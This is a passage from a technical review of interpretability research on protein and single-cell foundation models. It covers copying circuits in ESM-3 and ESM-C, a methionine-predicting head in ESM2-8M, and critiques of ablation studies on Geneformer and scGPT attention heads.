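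They scored every head and MLP by attribution patching with integrated gradients, then added components to the circuit in order of importance. Their measure of faithfulness for a circuit $c$ was

$$F(c) = \frac{\bar{L}(s \to \hat{s}) - \bar{L}(\hat{s})}{\bar{L}(s) - \bar{L}(\hat{s})}$$

Here $\bar{L}(s)$ is the intact model's average log probability for the correct amino acid. $\bar{L}(\hat{s})$ is the average when every component carries its counterfactual value, and $\bar{L}(s \to \hat{s})$ is the average when only the components outside the circuit carry their counterfactual values. Pomerants and colleagues accepted a circuit once $F$ reached 0.85.

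Because faithfulness is calculated from log probabilities, a circuit can be 85 percent faithful and still give the right answer a considerably lower probability than the intact model does. For example, if the intact model's average log probability is −0.1 and the fully ablated model's is −3.1, a circuit needs to average only −0.55 to reach 85 percent. The probability of the right answer would then fall from about 90 percent to 58 percent, though it would still be the model's top choice.

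In ESM-3, circuits for synthetic and identical repeats needed about 14 percent of the components, and circuits for approximate repeats needed about 17 percent. The approximate-repeat circuit also worked on the other two tasks, but the circuits for those tasks did not fully work on approximate repeats. This is consistent with a shared copying mechanism plus some extra components for handling mismatches. The approximate-repeat circuit's larger size gives it an advantage in ESM-3, but the same pattern held in ESM-C, where all three circuits were about the same size.

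The approximate circuit in ESM-C reportedly contains about 25 percent of the model's components. But its average counts, 109 heads and 34 MLPs, add up to 21 percent of the model's 684 components, so the share is uncertain by a few percentage points.

Pomerants and colleagues also tried shuffling the second copy, masking it and replacing its amino acids with unlikely substitutes. Each change disrupted the prediction much more than the same change to an unrelated segment equally far away. The resulting circuits shared a common core, and the likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits.

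Those small circuits probably do not omit much that matters, because they stayed about as faithful when the researchers ablated the remaining components with values from the other counterfactuals. They could have been small because they left out components that respond to both valine and isoleucine. These amino acids are chemically similar, so such a component has much the same output on the original and the counterfactual, and patching it has little effect.

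### Filling in one blank

Pomerants and colleagues propose a three-stage path through ESM-3. In the example above, the letter missing from the first copy is V, which appears in the second. Some heads in the early layers always attend a fixed distance away, such as one position back or two positions ahead. At both the blank and the V, heads like these can pick up the G just before and the F two places after. The two positions then carry similar information about their surroundings, even though one contains only a mask.

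Neurons in the early MLPs help match the copies where they differ. The first copy starts with R (arginine) and the second with K (lysine), which are both positively charged and often replace each other in evolution. If a neuron responds to either, later layers receive more similar inputs for the two starts.

In the middle layers, a few induction heads attend from the blank to the V in the other copy. They are the first components to directly raise the probability of V, the right answer. Neurons that respond to repeated regions often lower that probability, much as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small, although nobody has tested whether the reason is similar.

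Late MLPs then adjust the final probabilities, with a small contribution from heads that favour particular amino acids. The last MLP in ESM-3 lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, while late MLPs in ESM-C only raise it.

Estimates of the effect of each connection support this order. The scale in the table is arbitrary, and each figure is an average over the helpful connections of that type in ESM-3:

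| Component | Effect of the input on it | Its direct effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-offset heads | 24.7 | 2.6 |
| Amino-acid-biased heads | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| Induction heads | 0.8 | 40.9 |
| MLPs | 11.8 | 65.5 |

The fixed-offset heads read mostly from the input and barely affect the prediction directly, while the induction heads do the reverse. In ESM-C, the input also has a fairly strong direct effect on the induction heads, so the stages are less distinct.

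The evidence is weakest for the link between the fixed-offset heads and the induction heads. In text models, Xu tested the corresponding link by removing eight or nine previous-token heads. Copying accuracy fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and from 4.8 to 0.3 percent in OLMoE. But none of these models copied correctly more than 5 percent of the time before the removal, and removing random heads in OLMoE also cut accuracy to 1.3 percent. ESM-3 would suit this experiment much better because it fills in exact repeats correctly 99 percent of the time. Pomerants and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, and they describe the path as plausible.

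### The heads and neurons involved

Pomerants and colleagues ran the search five times on different samples of proteins and kept the heads that appeared in at least four of the resulting circuits:

| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 1,152 | 648 |
| Heads selected consistently | 149 | 102 |
| Fixed-offset heads | 99 | 62 |
| Amino-acid-biased heads | 43 | 28 |
| Induction heads | 7 | 12 |

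The selection of heads was quite stable. Of the 180 heads that appeared in at least one of the five ESM-3 circuits, 83 percent passed the test. The edges from attention heads in image models were much less stable, probably in part because edges are a finer unit than whole heads.

The researchers measured several properties of each head and grouped the heads with a clustering algorithm. One property was how consistently a head attends at the same distance. Another, the induction score, is the average of how much a head attends between matching positions in the two copies and how strongly its output favours the amino acid it attends to most. Because the score also measures the head's output, it is better evidence than an attention pattern alone. The induction heads in ESM-3 averaged 0.65 on this score, while the other two groups averaged less than 0.05.

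The line between fixed-offset heads and amino-acid-biased heads is less clear. For ESM-C, one of the two standard criteria for choosing the number of clusters favoured two, which would have merged these heads into one cluster. Pomerants and colleagues chose three because the result was easier to interpret.

Amino-acid-biased heads attend mainly to one or a few amino acids, either across the whole protein or only in part of it. Thirteen of these heads in ESM-3 and three in ESM-C also attend more sharply from positions inside the repeated segments. Pomerants and colleagues present this group as a biological specialisation that text models lack. That claim may be too strong, since a head in a text model that attended mostly to commas would score high on a similar measure. Attending to particular tokens may not be specific to protein models, even though the tokens themselves are.

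The search was much less selective with MLPs than with heads. The average approximate-repeat circuit in ESM-3 contains 158 heads (14 percent) and 46 of the 48 MLPs (96 percent). The overall figure of 17 percent is low mainly because the model has 24 heads for every MLP.

Within those MLPs, however, keeping about 3 percent of the neurons in each layer preserved most of the circuit's performance, although ESM-C needed about 7 percent. Individual neurons recurred less consistently across circuits than heads did. In ESM-3, 9,461 neurons appeared in at least one of the five circuits, but only 3,394 in four or more. Some of the rest may matter only for particular proteins.

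To find out what the consistent neurons respond to, Pomerants and colleagues compared each neuron's activity on a group of tokens with its activity on all other tokens. They used AUROC, a score that is 1 if the neuron separates the two perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The groups included single amino acids, sets of amino acids with similar chemistry, sets whose members often replace each other in evolution, and tokens inside the repeated segments. The neurons most often matched single amino acids, followed by the evolutionary sets.

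Some of these neurons are very specific. One in layer 2 of ESM-3 identifies proline and glycine with an AUROC of 0.997. Both amino acids disrupt the spiral shape known as a helix. The researchers found no such neuron in ESM-C, perhaps because ESM-3 also trained on protein structures. Another neuron in ESM-3 is active almost only at the position that matches the blank, from which the model has to retrieve the answer.

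The evidence for evolutionary sets in general is weaker than these examples suggest. The researchers compared each neuron with 110 overlapping sets and kept the best match, so a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of amino acids could still match one of them fairly well. Their baseline was the scores for random collections of tokens. Random sets of amino acids would be a harder test, because they would show whether the neurons respond to evolutionary relatives in particular.

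The choice of counterfactual probably did not create the pattern. When Pomerants and colleagues searched again with shuffled segments, they recovered 83 percent of the neurons, including 74 percent of those matched to a biological set.

### Where the copying fails

The models make most of their mistakes on repeats that are both short and very different. These are the accuracies for ESM-3:

| Positions that differ | 1–10 amino acids long | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 or more |
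|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 77% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 25–50% | 45% | 63% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

The induction heads show a similar limit. Pomerants and colleagues took identical repeats and gradually mutated one copy, but kept the amino acid that matched the blank. The estimated contribution of the induction heads held steady at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came when 30 to 40 percent of positions differed in segments of 10 amino acids, about 70 percent in segments of 20, and 75 to 80 percent in segments of 30. Longer segments apparently leave enough matching neighbours for the heads to find the right place.

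Both models did badly when one copy had gained or lost amino acids. When the blank was next to such a gap, ESM-3 filled it correctly 42.9 percent of the time and ESM-C 48.1 percent. Fixed-offset heads may explain this. An insertion shifts everything on one side of it, so a head that attends three places to the right reaches different amino acids in the two copies. Pomerants and colleagues left these cases out of the circuit analysis because accuracy was too low, so nobody has tested this.

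Models can still copy to some extent despite insertions. Kantroo and colleagues mutated one copy of a segment with a mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions. ESM2 still predicted the mutated copy better when the intact copy was present, even when half of the positions differed. The low scores for ESM-3 and ESM-C come from blanks right beside a gap, where the surroundings help least.

The circuit also describes only successful copying. For approximate repeats, the researchers kept only proteins where the model was right at more than 80 percent of the eligible positions and the counterfactual changed its answer. Natural proteins contain clues to a missing amino acid besides the second copy, and this selection reduces the role of those clues.

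### How close the match with text is

Of the attention heads found in protein models, induction heads most closely resemble those in text models. ESM-3 has 7 and ESM-C has 12, similar to the 3 in Pythia 1B and 11 in Pythia 410M that Xu counted with a single cutoff, though the criteria for the protein and text models differ. The heads in the protein models attend to the expected place and copy what they find there. The remaining test of whether this head type carries over is to remove the induction heads alone and measure the damage. Pomerants and colleagues did not do this, but their gradient-based estimates suggest that the damage would be large.

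However, the circuit around these heads has to work differently in a protein model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in text, a previous-token head usually changes the induction head's keys. The query can just describe the current word, which the model can see. In a protein model the current position is masked, so the query also has to contain information about the neighbouring amino acids. Pomerants and colleagues treat each head's inputs as a whole, so their results do not show whether fixed-offset heads supply the queries, the keys or both.

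The large role of MLPs in protein models is not necessarily a difference from text models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that copying also becomes more complex in text models with more layers and MLPs, and GPT-2 small can't do the IOI task without its MLPs.

Approximate matching is the clearest addition to the text template. A researcher who expected exact repeats, like those in the early induction experiments, would have found the induction heads in ESM-3 but might have missed the neurons that lead the model to treat arginine and lysine as similar. The text template described the copying step well but was a poor guide to how the model decides which two positions correspond.

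### Why ESM2-8M predicts methionine

Cells start building nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, although they often remove it later. ESM2-8M has learned to predict methionine in the first position. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first amino acid in 63 test sequences, the model's top prediction was methionine in 57 of them. The sequences included shuffled proteins and random strings, so the prediction hardly depends on the rest of the sequence.

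All six exceptions were chains of one repeated amino acid, and methionine came second in each. To find out why, Jedryszek and Crook put a blank in front of longer and longer chains of alanine. The logit for methionine stayed roughly constant while the logit for alanine rose, overtaking it after nine or ten repeats.

The model also predicted methionine for most of 500 natural proteins whose recorded sequence starts with a different amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that it retrieves a default for the first position rather than using evidence in the protein. The mistakes alone would not prove this, since the rest of the chain may not contain enough information for a better prediction. The results on random strings are more convincing, because those strings contain no evidence that a protein could start there.

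ESM2-8M has six layers of 20 heads each. Jedryszek and Crook zeroed the output of each attention layer and each MLP at the hidden position only. Removing the attention in layer 6 broke the methionine prediction in 91 percent of sequences, and removing any other attention layer or MLP did not cause widespread failure. Removing head 6.8 alone (counting layers from one and heads from zero) broke the prediction in about 65 percent.

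Head 6.8 attends almost entirely to the start token, a special token before the first amino acid. Blocking only its attention to that token did as much damage as removing the head. The head's output vector points more towards the methionine logit (cosine similarity about 0.37) than towards any other amino acid's logit. No other head in the layer has an output that points as closely towards methionine. So the start token stores a signal for methionine, and head 6.8 carries it to the blank.

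The gap between 65 and 91 percent means that other heads in layer 6 can sometimes supply enough of the signal. Jedryszek and Crook describe the loss of the start token's values at head 6.8 as catastrophic, because only 1.8 percent of the predictions survived. But that test also removed those values from the earlier heads in the circuit. Head 6.8 is clearly the main route, but the model can still predict methionine without it in about a third of the sequences.

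### Two heads, or three MLPs and a layer

The start token is present in every sequence, so something has to stop head 6.8 from writing methionine everywhere. Jedryszek and Crook looked for earlier components that tell the head when to act, by removing components greedily at the hidden position until the prediction failed. Two heads stood out, 6.8 and 1.8. They then measured how often these heads restored the methionine prediction:

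| Components | Methionine predicted |
|---|---|
| Head 6.8 alone | 5% |
| Head 1.8 alone | 50% |
| Outputs of both, added without interaction | 15% |
| Both, with head 1.8 feeding into head 6.8 | 100% |

The last row supports the idea that head 1.8 helps build the query that head 6.8 uses. But adding the two outputs worked less well than head 1.8 alone, which is odd if the only change was to add a helpful signal. The conditions probably differ in some other way too, so the size of the jump from 15 to 100 percent is hard to interpret.

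The set of essential components changed when Jedryszek and Crook ablated components at every position. The most common minimal circuit then consisted of the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4 and the attention in layer 6. The earlier tests had not ablated components at the start token, so the full model still computed the signal that head 6.8 reads there. Once components were ablated at the start token too, the two attention layers alone never produced methionine.

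The MLPs seem to prepare both ends of the connection. The circuit always succeeded when they worked at both the start token and the blank, and always failed when they worked at only one. In another test, though, MLPs at the start token alone were enough for 80 percent of sequences if the attention in layers 1 and 6 still worked at the blank. Perhaps the attention in layer 1 can replace the MLPs in building the query.

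"Two heads" therefore fairly describes what has to happen at the blank, but it leaves out computation elsewhere that the prediction also depends on.

### How the model recognises the first position

Jedryszek and Crook next patched activations from a run with the first amino acid hidden into a run with a later one hidden. Patching the start token had almost no effect, so it holds the same signal in both runs. Patching layer 6's attention output at the hidden position fully restored the methionine prediction. The query therefore distinguishes the first position from later ones.

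That query depends partly on rotary position encoding, a common way of telling a transformer where each token stands. The model rotates every query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so the match between them depends on how far apart they are. Each query in ESM2-8M consists of eight pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates at its own speed. The attention score, before normalisation, adds up the eight contributions:

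$$Q \cdot K = \sum_{f=0}^{7} \lVert Q_f \rVert \, \lVert K_f \rVert \cos\theta_f$$

A pair contributes a lot if its query and key are long and point in similar directions. Rotation changes only the angle $\theta_f$, so any change in the query's length $\lVert Q_f \rVert$ must come from the outputs of earlier layers.

The query's length and direction both changed when the blank moved from the first position to one further inside the protein. In the fastest pair, which makes a full turn about every six positions, the query shrank to a seventh of its length, and its cosine with the start token's key fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Across all the pairs, Jedryszek and Crook attribute 39 percent of the drop in score to length and 61 percent to direction. The split is rough, since the share for length ranges from 15 to 62 percent depending on which position is the reference.

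Giving head 6.8 both the query content and the rotation from the first position produced methionine in 93 percent of cases. Neither was enough alone. Combining the first position's query content with a later position's rotation produced methionine in 34 percent of cases, and the reverse combination did so in 1 percent.

The query content comes from more than one head. Jedryszek and Crook hid a later amino acid and gave earlier heads the rotation of the first position, adding heads one at a time. Changing five heads made the model predict methionine at 72 percent of these positions, and changing twelve raised this to 79 percent. Most of the twelve respond to position alone, but head 4.3 depends largely on other information that nobody has identified.

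### Competition from the rest of the model

Head 6.8 loses much of its signal away from the first position, but other parts of the model also hold methionine back there. Jedryszek and Crook compared the full model with the isolated circuit, with and without rotary encoding:

| | Methionine at the first position | Methionine at later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 0% |
| Full model without rotation | 100% | 0% |
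| Isolated circuit | 100% | 41% |
| Isolated circuit without rotation | 100% | 100% |

They take the 41 percent as evidence of competition. In the full model, circuits that use the surrounding amino acids outweigh the prediction of methionine everywhere except at the start, and removing those circuits lets the model predict methionine. This fits the experiment with chains of alanine, where the top prediction changed although the logit for methionine did not.

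However, the isolated circuit is a damaged model with most of its outputs set to zero, so some of the extra methionine could be a side effect of the test, like the behaviour Nainani and colleagues found when they isolated the IOI circuit. Removing only the competing circuits would show whether it is, and Jedryszek and Crook list finding those circuits as the next step.

One of their other tests adds little. They copied the activity of head 6.8 from ordinary sequences into chains of a single amino acid, and methionine still lost. But if the methionine signal is roughly constant, as they argue, those chains already contained it, so the copying would not have made it much stronger.

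Jedryszek and Crook see parallels with text models in how earlier heads build a query for a later one and how heads use the first token as a reference point. But in text induction heads, the earlier head passes on information about a word, while most of the earlier heads in the protein model pass on a position. Head 6.8 also differs from a name mover because it writes a stored answer that isn't in the input.

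As in OLMo 1B, discarding heads that attend to the first token would have removed useful ones, including the most important head in this circuit. The evidence is limited to one very small model, and nobody has shown that ESM-3 or even a larger ESM2 predicts methionine this way.

### How many heads protein models use

The protein circuits look about as concentrated as the IOI circuit, but the figures come from different tests:

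| Model and behaviour | Heads | Share | What the count means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 26 of 144 | 18% | Keep 87% of the logit difference |
| ESM-3, approximate repeats | 149 of 1,152 | 13% | Consistently in circuits with 85% faithfulness |
| ESM-C, approximate repeats | 102 of 648 | 16% | Consistently in circuits with 85% faithfulness |
| ESM2-8M, methionine | 2 of 120 | 2% | Needed at the blank, with other positions intact |
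| ESM2-8M, recognising the first position | 13 of 120 | 11% | Produce methionine at 79% of later positions |

The 85 percent threshold applies to the log probability of the right amino acid among all the alternatives, while the 87 percent threshold applies to the gap between the scores of two names. The ablations also differed. Wang and colleagues substituted average values and kept each head at only one position, whereas Pomerants and colleagues substituted values from a matched protein. It is reasonable to conclude that most heads are dispensable for these tasks in both domains, but the figures were obtained too differently to show that one domain needs a smaller share of its heads than the other.

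The absolute number of heads also matters for explaining a circuit. The ESM-3 circuit has 149 heads, nearly six times as many as the IOI circuit, and Pomerants and colleagues explain them by group instead of one by one.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search in models that handle both images and text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, they report that circuits contained 7 percent of components on average for tasks posed in text and 15 percent for the same tasks posed as images. These shares can't be compared with the 14 to 17 percent for ESM-3, because the researchers counted every head and every MLP neuron separately at each position and stopped at 80 percent faithfulness.

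Very few heads seem to carry information about a protein's folded shape. Two amino acids are in contact if they lie close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart in the chain. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 6 of the 480 heads in the model ProtBERT-BFD carried most of this information. In ESM-1b, another 2021 study selected about 102 of 660 heads by fitting a weight to each, but averaging the ten best of them predicted contacts more accurately.

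Thorstenson chose heads by testing them on ten proteins of known structure. On 29 other proteins, the average attention of ten heads in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 identified contacts with 46 percent precision, compared with 40 percent for a single head. The smallest ESM-2 did best with three heads, while the larger version needed seven to ten because different heads worked best for different proteins.

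These counts show where a researcher can read contact information, but identifying a circuit would also require evidence that the model uses that information. Thorstenson did not remove the heads to check whether the model's predictions got worse. Other researchers have traced contact prediction through learned features instead of heads.

The pattern also depends on how the model was trained, with contact heads hardest to find in the protein models trained most like GPT-2. ProGen2-xlarge predicts the next amino acid from left to right, as GPT-2 does with words. The single-head method reached only 19 percent precision in that model, against 68 percent in ESM-2 on the same proteins, and did even worse in a smaller ProGen2. Thorstenson does not attribute the gap to the direction of training alone, since the models differ in other ways.

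## Attention heads in models of single cells

Thorstenson read a protein's contacts from a few attention heads but did not show that the model uses those heads. Researchers have hoped to similarly read which genes control which others from attention in models of single cells, but this has worked much less well. The strongest negative evidence comes from Kendiukhov's 37 analyses of Geneformer and scGPT, which include an ablation study of Geneformer's heads.

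### From gene lists to gene regulation

Sequencing a single cell shows how active each of thousands of genes is. Geneformer takes a list of the cell's active genes, ordered by their scaled activity. *Mouse-Geneformer* compares this list to a sentence. During training, Geneformer fills in hidden genes, much as ESM-3 fills in hidden amino acids. scGPT takes each gene together with its measured activity. According to *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), the version of Geneformer that Kendiukhov ablated has 18 layers of 18 heads, 324 in total, while scGPT has 12 layers of 8 heads.

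Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that turn the activity of other genes up or down. A map of gene regulation has an entry for each pair of regulator and target, and an attention head computes a number for each pair of tokens. *Single-cell foundation models*, a 2025 review, suggests that certain heads may focus on regulatory links. The procedure in *scPRINT* extracts a gene network from Geneformer by averaging the attention of all the heads.

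A head might also attend from one gene to another because the two tend to be active in the same cells, even if neither controls the other. CRISPRi experiments can help distinguish control from shared activity, because researchers silence one chosen gene and see which others change. Kendiukhov used CRISPRi data on more than 640,000 cells from K562, a leukaemia cell line, to test whether attention between the silenced gene and each other gene predicts which ones change.

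### Attention and simpler predictors

By the study's criteria, silencing a gene affected about 56 of the 1,999 others on average. Kendiukhov evaluated predictions by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen affected gene scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so chance is again 0.5.

Attention in layer 13 of Geneformer scored 0.704 at predicting which genes change when researchers silence another gene. Correlation between the genes' activity, which requires no model, scored 0.703. A gene's variance, meaning how much its activity differs between cells, scored 0.881 on a slightly different selection of experiments. Variance ranks genes the same way whichever gene is silenced, and it probably scores well because highly variable genes are more likely to show a detectable change after almost any intervention.

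Kendiukhov tested whether attention adds anything to such simple measures. A predictor combining each gene's variance, average activity and share of cells with no detected activity reached 0.895, and adding attention changed this by −0.0004. The test included 559,720 pairs of genes, so a small sample can't explain the lack of improvement.

The comparison with correlation came out differently in other data:

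| Cells and experiment | Layer | Attention | Correlation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562, genes silenced | 13 | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.881 |
| K562, described as genes switched on | 13 | 0.55 | 0.65 | – |
| RPE1 retinal cells, genes silenced | 15 | 0.748 | 0.658 | 0.866 |

Part of the advantage in RPE1 comes from the choice of layer, since attention in layer 13 beat correlation there by only 0.036. Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 in advance, using separate data from brain tissue. Layer 15 also did better in K562, at 0.743, but still well below variance. In RPE1, the three simple measures together reached 0.942, and adding attention raised this by 0.0001. Data on T cells and neurons covered only seven perturbed genes each, too few to support a conclusion.

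These results concern which genes change, which isn't quite the same as which genes a transcription factor controls. A cell may compensate for the loss of a regulator, so that its target barely changes, and many of the genes that do change are affected only indirectly. The journal version of the study, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), separates the two questions. It also adds a test on simulated data, where the same analysis did detect planted links between genes.

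Attention does better at recovering known regulation. On pairs from TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their targets, layer 15 scored 0.750, compared with 0.649 for correlation. Controlling for correlation between the two genes left 97 percent of the association with TRRUST intact. But when Kendiukhov controlled for the genes' expression properties, layer 13's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76 percent of its signal above chance. Attention therefore seems to reflect properties of individual genes more than co-expression between pairs. The journal version no longer has "co-expression" in its title.

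Averaging attention over many kinds of cell could also hide links that exist in only one kind. Kendiukhov proposes grouping similar cells first and reports that this recovers known regulation up to 1.85 times as well. But the supplement lists the same ratio for simulated networks, and the gains on real Geneformer attention were much smaller. AUROC rose by at most 0.060, in layer 8, and didn't improve in layer 13.

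The residual stream may be a better place to look for signs of gene regulation. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measured how similar the vectors for two genes are in each layer of scGPT. Adding these similarities to simple expression measures raised the AUROC for known regulatory pairs from 0.505 to 0.627 in kidney cells, and by 0.027 to 0.042 in three other data sets. The gain shrank to at most 0.003 when the test pairs shared neither regulator nor target with the training pairs. So the similarities help extend what researchers already know about particular genes, but they are not a general sign of regulation.

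*Central Dogma Transformer II* reports a more positive result for attention, in a model that takes both DNA and gene activity as input. Of the 100 genes that received most attention from the gene GFI1B, 28 were also among the 100 that changed most when researchers silenced GFI1B, compared with about four expected by chance. The overlap is substantial, but it concerns only one gene, and chance is an easy baseline to beat. A list of the 100 most variable genes might beat it too.

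### Removing Geneformer's heads

For the ablation study, Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched the regulatory pairs in TRRUST. The top five had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75, against an average of 0.58. Kendiukhov then zeroed groups of heads and recalculated how well attention predicted the genes affected by silencing, using 2,000 untreated K562 cells and 280 silenced genes. The intact model scored 0.704. The table shows how much the score fell:

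| Heads removed | Best match with known regulation | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

None of the drops in the middle column is statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads caused a statistically significant drop, to 0.697, while removing the five heads that matched TRRUST worst raised the score slightly, to 0.706.

Kendiukhov also tried a gentler intervention that makes a head spread its attention evenly over all genes but otherwise leaves it working. Doing this to the ten top-ranked heads had no significant effect, and doing it to the top five lowered the score by just 0.0004.

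Kendiukhov concludes from these results that the information needed to predict the effects of silencing is spread redundantly across the network, not concentrated in a small group of "regulatory" heads. Kendiukhov contrasts this with text models, where researchers have found heads with identifiable functions. The paper's suggested explanation is that the information about silencing lies in what heads copy and in the MLPs rather than in attention patterns.

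A follow-up test did not support the claim about copying. Kendiukhov scored each pair of genes by the similarity of what a head delivered to them. This score reached only 0.587 at best, well below attention itself. But two genes can receive similar information from a third without either passing information to the other. Measuring the vector that a head passes from one gene to another would be a more direct test.

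### What the ablations could detect

The evidence for distributed redundancy is weaker than it looks, mainly because Kendiukhov derived predictions about silencing a gene from Geneformer's attention weights rather than having the model make them. The ablations therefore tested whether removing some heads changes how well the remaining attention matches a laboratory experiment. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, removed heads from GPT-2 small and measured how strongly the model's output favored one of two names.

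It also matters which layer's attention supplied the score. Kendiukhov doesn't say for the ablations, but the baseline of 0.704 is the same as the score for layer 13, the study's main layer. If the score did come from layer 13, removing anything that acts later could not affect it. The results fit this exactly:

| Part removed | Acts before or after layer 13's attention | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
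| MLP in layer 8 | Before | −0.0053 |
| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | After | 0.0000 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | After | 0.0000 |
| MLP in layer 15 | After | 0.0000 |

Removing the three MLPs disturbed the model's internal activity more than any other intervention Kendiukhov checked, so a score taken from a later layer would very likely have changed. The three results of exactly zero change are therefore almost certainly uninformative. Kendiukhov counts them as one of three independent kinds of evidence for redundancy, but they would look the same whether or not the model was redundant.

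The same problem probably affects the comparison with random heads. Attention matches TRRUST best in some of the last layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to influence layer 13. With a second ranking, which also favoured heads in layers whose attention predicted the effects of silencing well, the change was exactly zero for both the top five and the top ten heads. Random heads are drawn from the whole model, so about two thirds of them would come before layer 13. They could lower the score by a larger amount just because more of them can affect it. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked ones would have avoided this.

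The random results are also erratic, and they don't establish that random heads matter more than the top-ranked ones. Removing 50 random heads had almost no effect, and less than removing the 50 top-ranked heads did. In an earlier round of tests, only one of three random draws lowered the score significantly. Even the drop from 0.704 to 0.697 is about 3 percent of the distance between the original score and chance.

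The order was reversed for Geneformer's own output. Making the ten top-ranked heads spread their attention evenly changed the model's logits about 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. Kendiukhov presents this as proof that the intervention worked and that the lack of effect on the score is real, but it is also evidence that these heads matter for what Geneformer computes. The size of the difference is uncertain, because later heads have a more direct route to the output and the random heads probably came from earlier layers on average. A change in the logits also doesn't show that Geneformer needs these heads. Testing that would require measuring whether the intervention makes the model worse at filling in hidden genes.

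The contrast with text models is doubtful too, even if one accepts the ablation results. Kendiukhov removed at most 15 percent of the heads. Bansal and colleagues could remove about 70 percent of the heads in OPT-66B with little loss of accuracy, and GPT-2 small's performance barely dropped when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers. Text models normally tolerate losing heads, including models in which researchers have found circuits. Kendiukhov's experiment also doesn't distinguish a head that does nothing from one that other heads can replace.

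A single head in a cell model can also contain useful information. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, used the attention weights of three heads to build a small standalone program that represents how blood cells develop. Reducing the program to one head, head 5 in layer 2, caused no significant loss. As with the contact heads in protein models, this result doesn't show that scGPT depends on that head.

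### Patching effects that do not add up

Kendiukhov also argues that researchers can't trust rankings from patching parts one at a time, because the separate effects often don't add up to the combined one. A fairer measure of a part's importance is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution when one adds the parts in every possible order. If $\hat{m}_i$ is the measured effect of patching part $i$ alone and $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value, then

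$$\phi_i = \hat{m}_i - \varepsilon_i + \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \ge 2} \frac{\mu(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is any set of two or more parts that includes part $i$. The interaction $\mu(S)$ is the effect of patching the whole set beyond what its smaller subsets explain, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error.

Suppose patching either head A or head B alone restores a logit difference of 3, and patching both also restores 3. The separate effects add up to 6, so the interaction is −3. Splitting the interaction equally gives each head a Shapley value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, half its effect when patched alone.

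Measuring every interaction would take far too many runs. Kendiukhov therefore compares the total effect $TE$ with the sum of the separate effects and allows for the standard error $SE$ of the difference:

$$R = TE - \sum_i \hat{m}_i \qquad\qquad A_{\text{lb}} = \max\big(0,\; |R| - 1.96\, SE(R)\big)$$

$A_{\text{lb}}$ is a lower bound because positive and negative interactions can cancel. In the invented example, with no measurement error, it is 3, as large as the total effect.

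Kendiukhov applied this to patching experiments on scGPT with immune, kidney and lung cells. The bound was above zero in 10 of 16 comparisons, and its median was 72.5 percent of the total effect. Even on the mildest assumption about interactions, Kendiukhov could guarantee the order of only 6.7 percent of the pairs of parts. The percentages of the total effect are less reliable where that effect is small, since dividing by a small number inflates them. But the basic finding is plausible, and *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that Geneformer's learned features also overlap in their effects.

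This is a good reason to distrust a list of "most important" heads, but it doesn't make cell models different from text models. Removing Xu's four code-word heads together reduced accuracy far more than their separate effects would suggest, yet they still formed an identifiable group. When effects aren't additive, researchers have to test heads in groups, as Wang and colleagues did to check whether their circuit was complete.

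### An experiment closer to IOI

To look for a circuit like the one for IOI, a researcher would start with something Geneformer itself does. One possible experiment involves GATA1, a transcription factor that controls many genes in blood cells:

1. Take the gene lists of K562 cells and hide a known target of GATA1. Record the logit of the hidden gene minus that of a plausible wrong gene.
2. Replace GATA1 with another transcription factor that isn't already in the list, and check whether the logit difference falls. As a control, replace a gene that is often active alongside the target but doesn't regulate it.
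3. If GATA1 matters more than the control, use path patching to find the heads that carry information about it to the hidden position.
4. Ablate all the other heads, using their outputs on the altered lists, and measure how much of the logit difference remains. Compare this with random sets of heads from the same layers.

The second step is essential because, if replacing GATA1 makes no difference, there is no behaviour for a circuit to explain. GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but Kendiukhov's experiments don't establish that Geneformer uses a regulator to predict its target.

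Some of the redundancy that Kendiukhov attributes to the network could come from the data. Changing one name in an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence changes the right answer, but the K562 cells in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* have about 2,000 genes each on average, and many other genes may carry the same information about the target as GATA1 does.

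Real cells in which researchers have silenced GATA1 would make a more thorough counterfactual, because the expression of related genes would have changed too. But the genes would also be in a different order, so a head's output at the same position would correspond to different genes in the two cells. Patching would have to match outputs by gene rather than by position, and the change in order could itself affect the prediction.

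## Circuits built from learned features in biological models

A map of attention heads can show where information moves in a protein or cell model, but not what the information is. Many heads also have more than one function, as Kissane and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. MLPs are even less informative as units. The ESM-3 circuit for repeated segments includes 46 of the model's 48 MLPs, so listing them explains very little.

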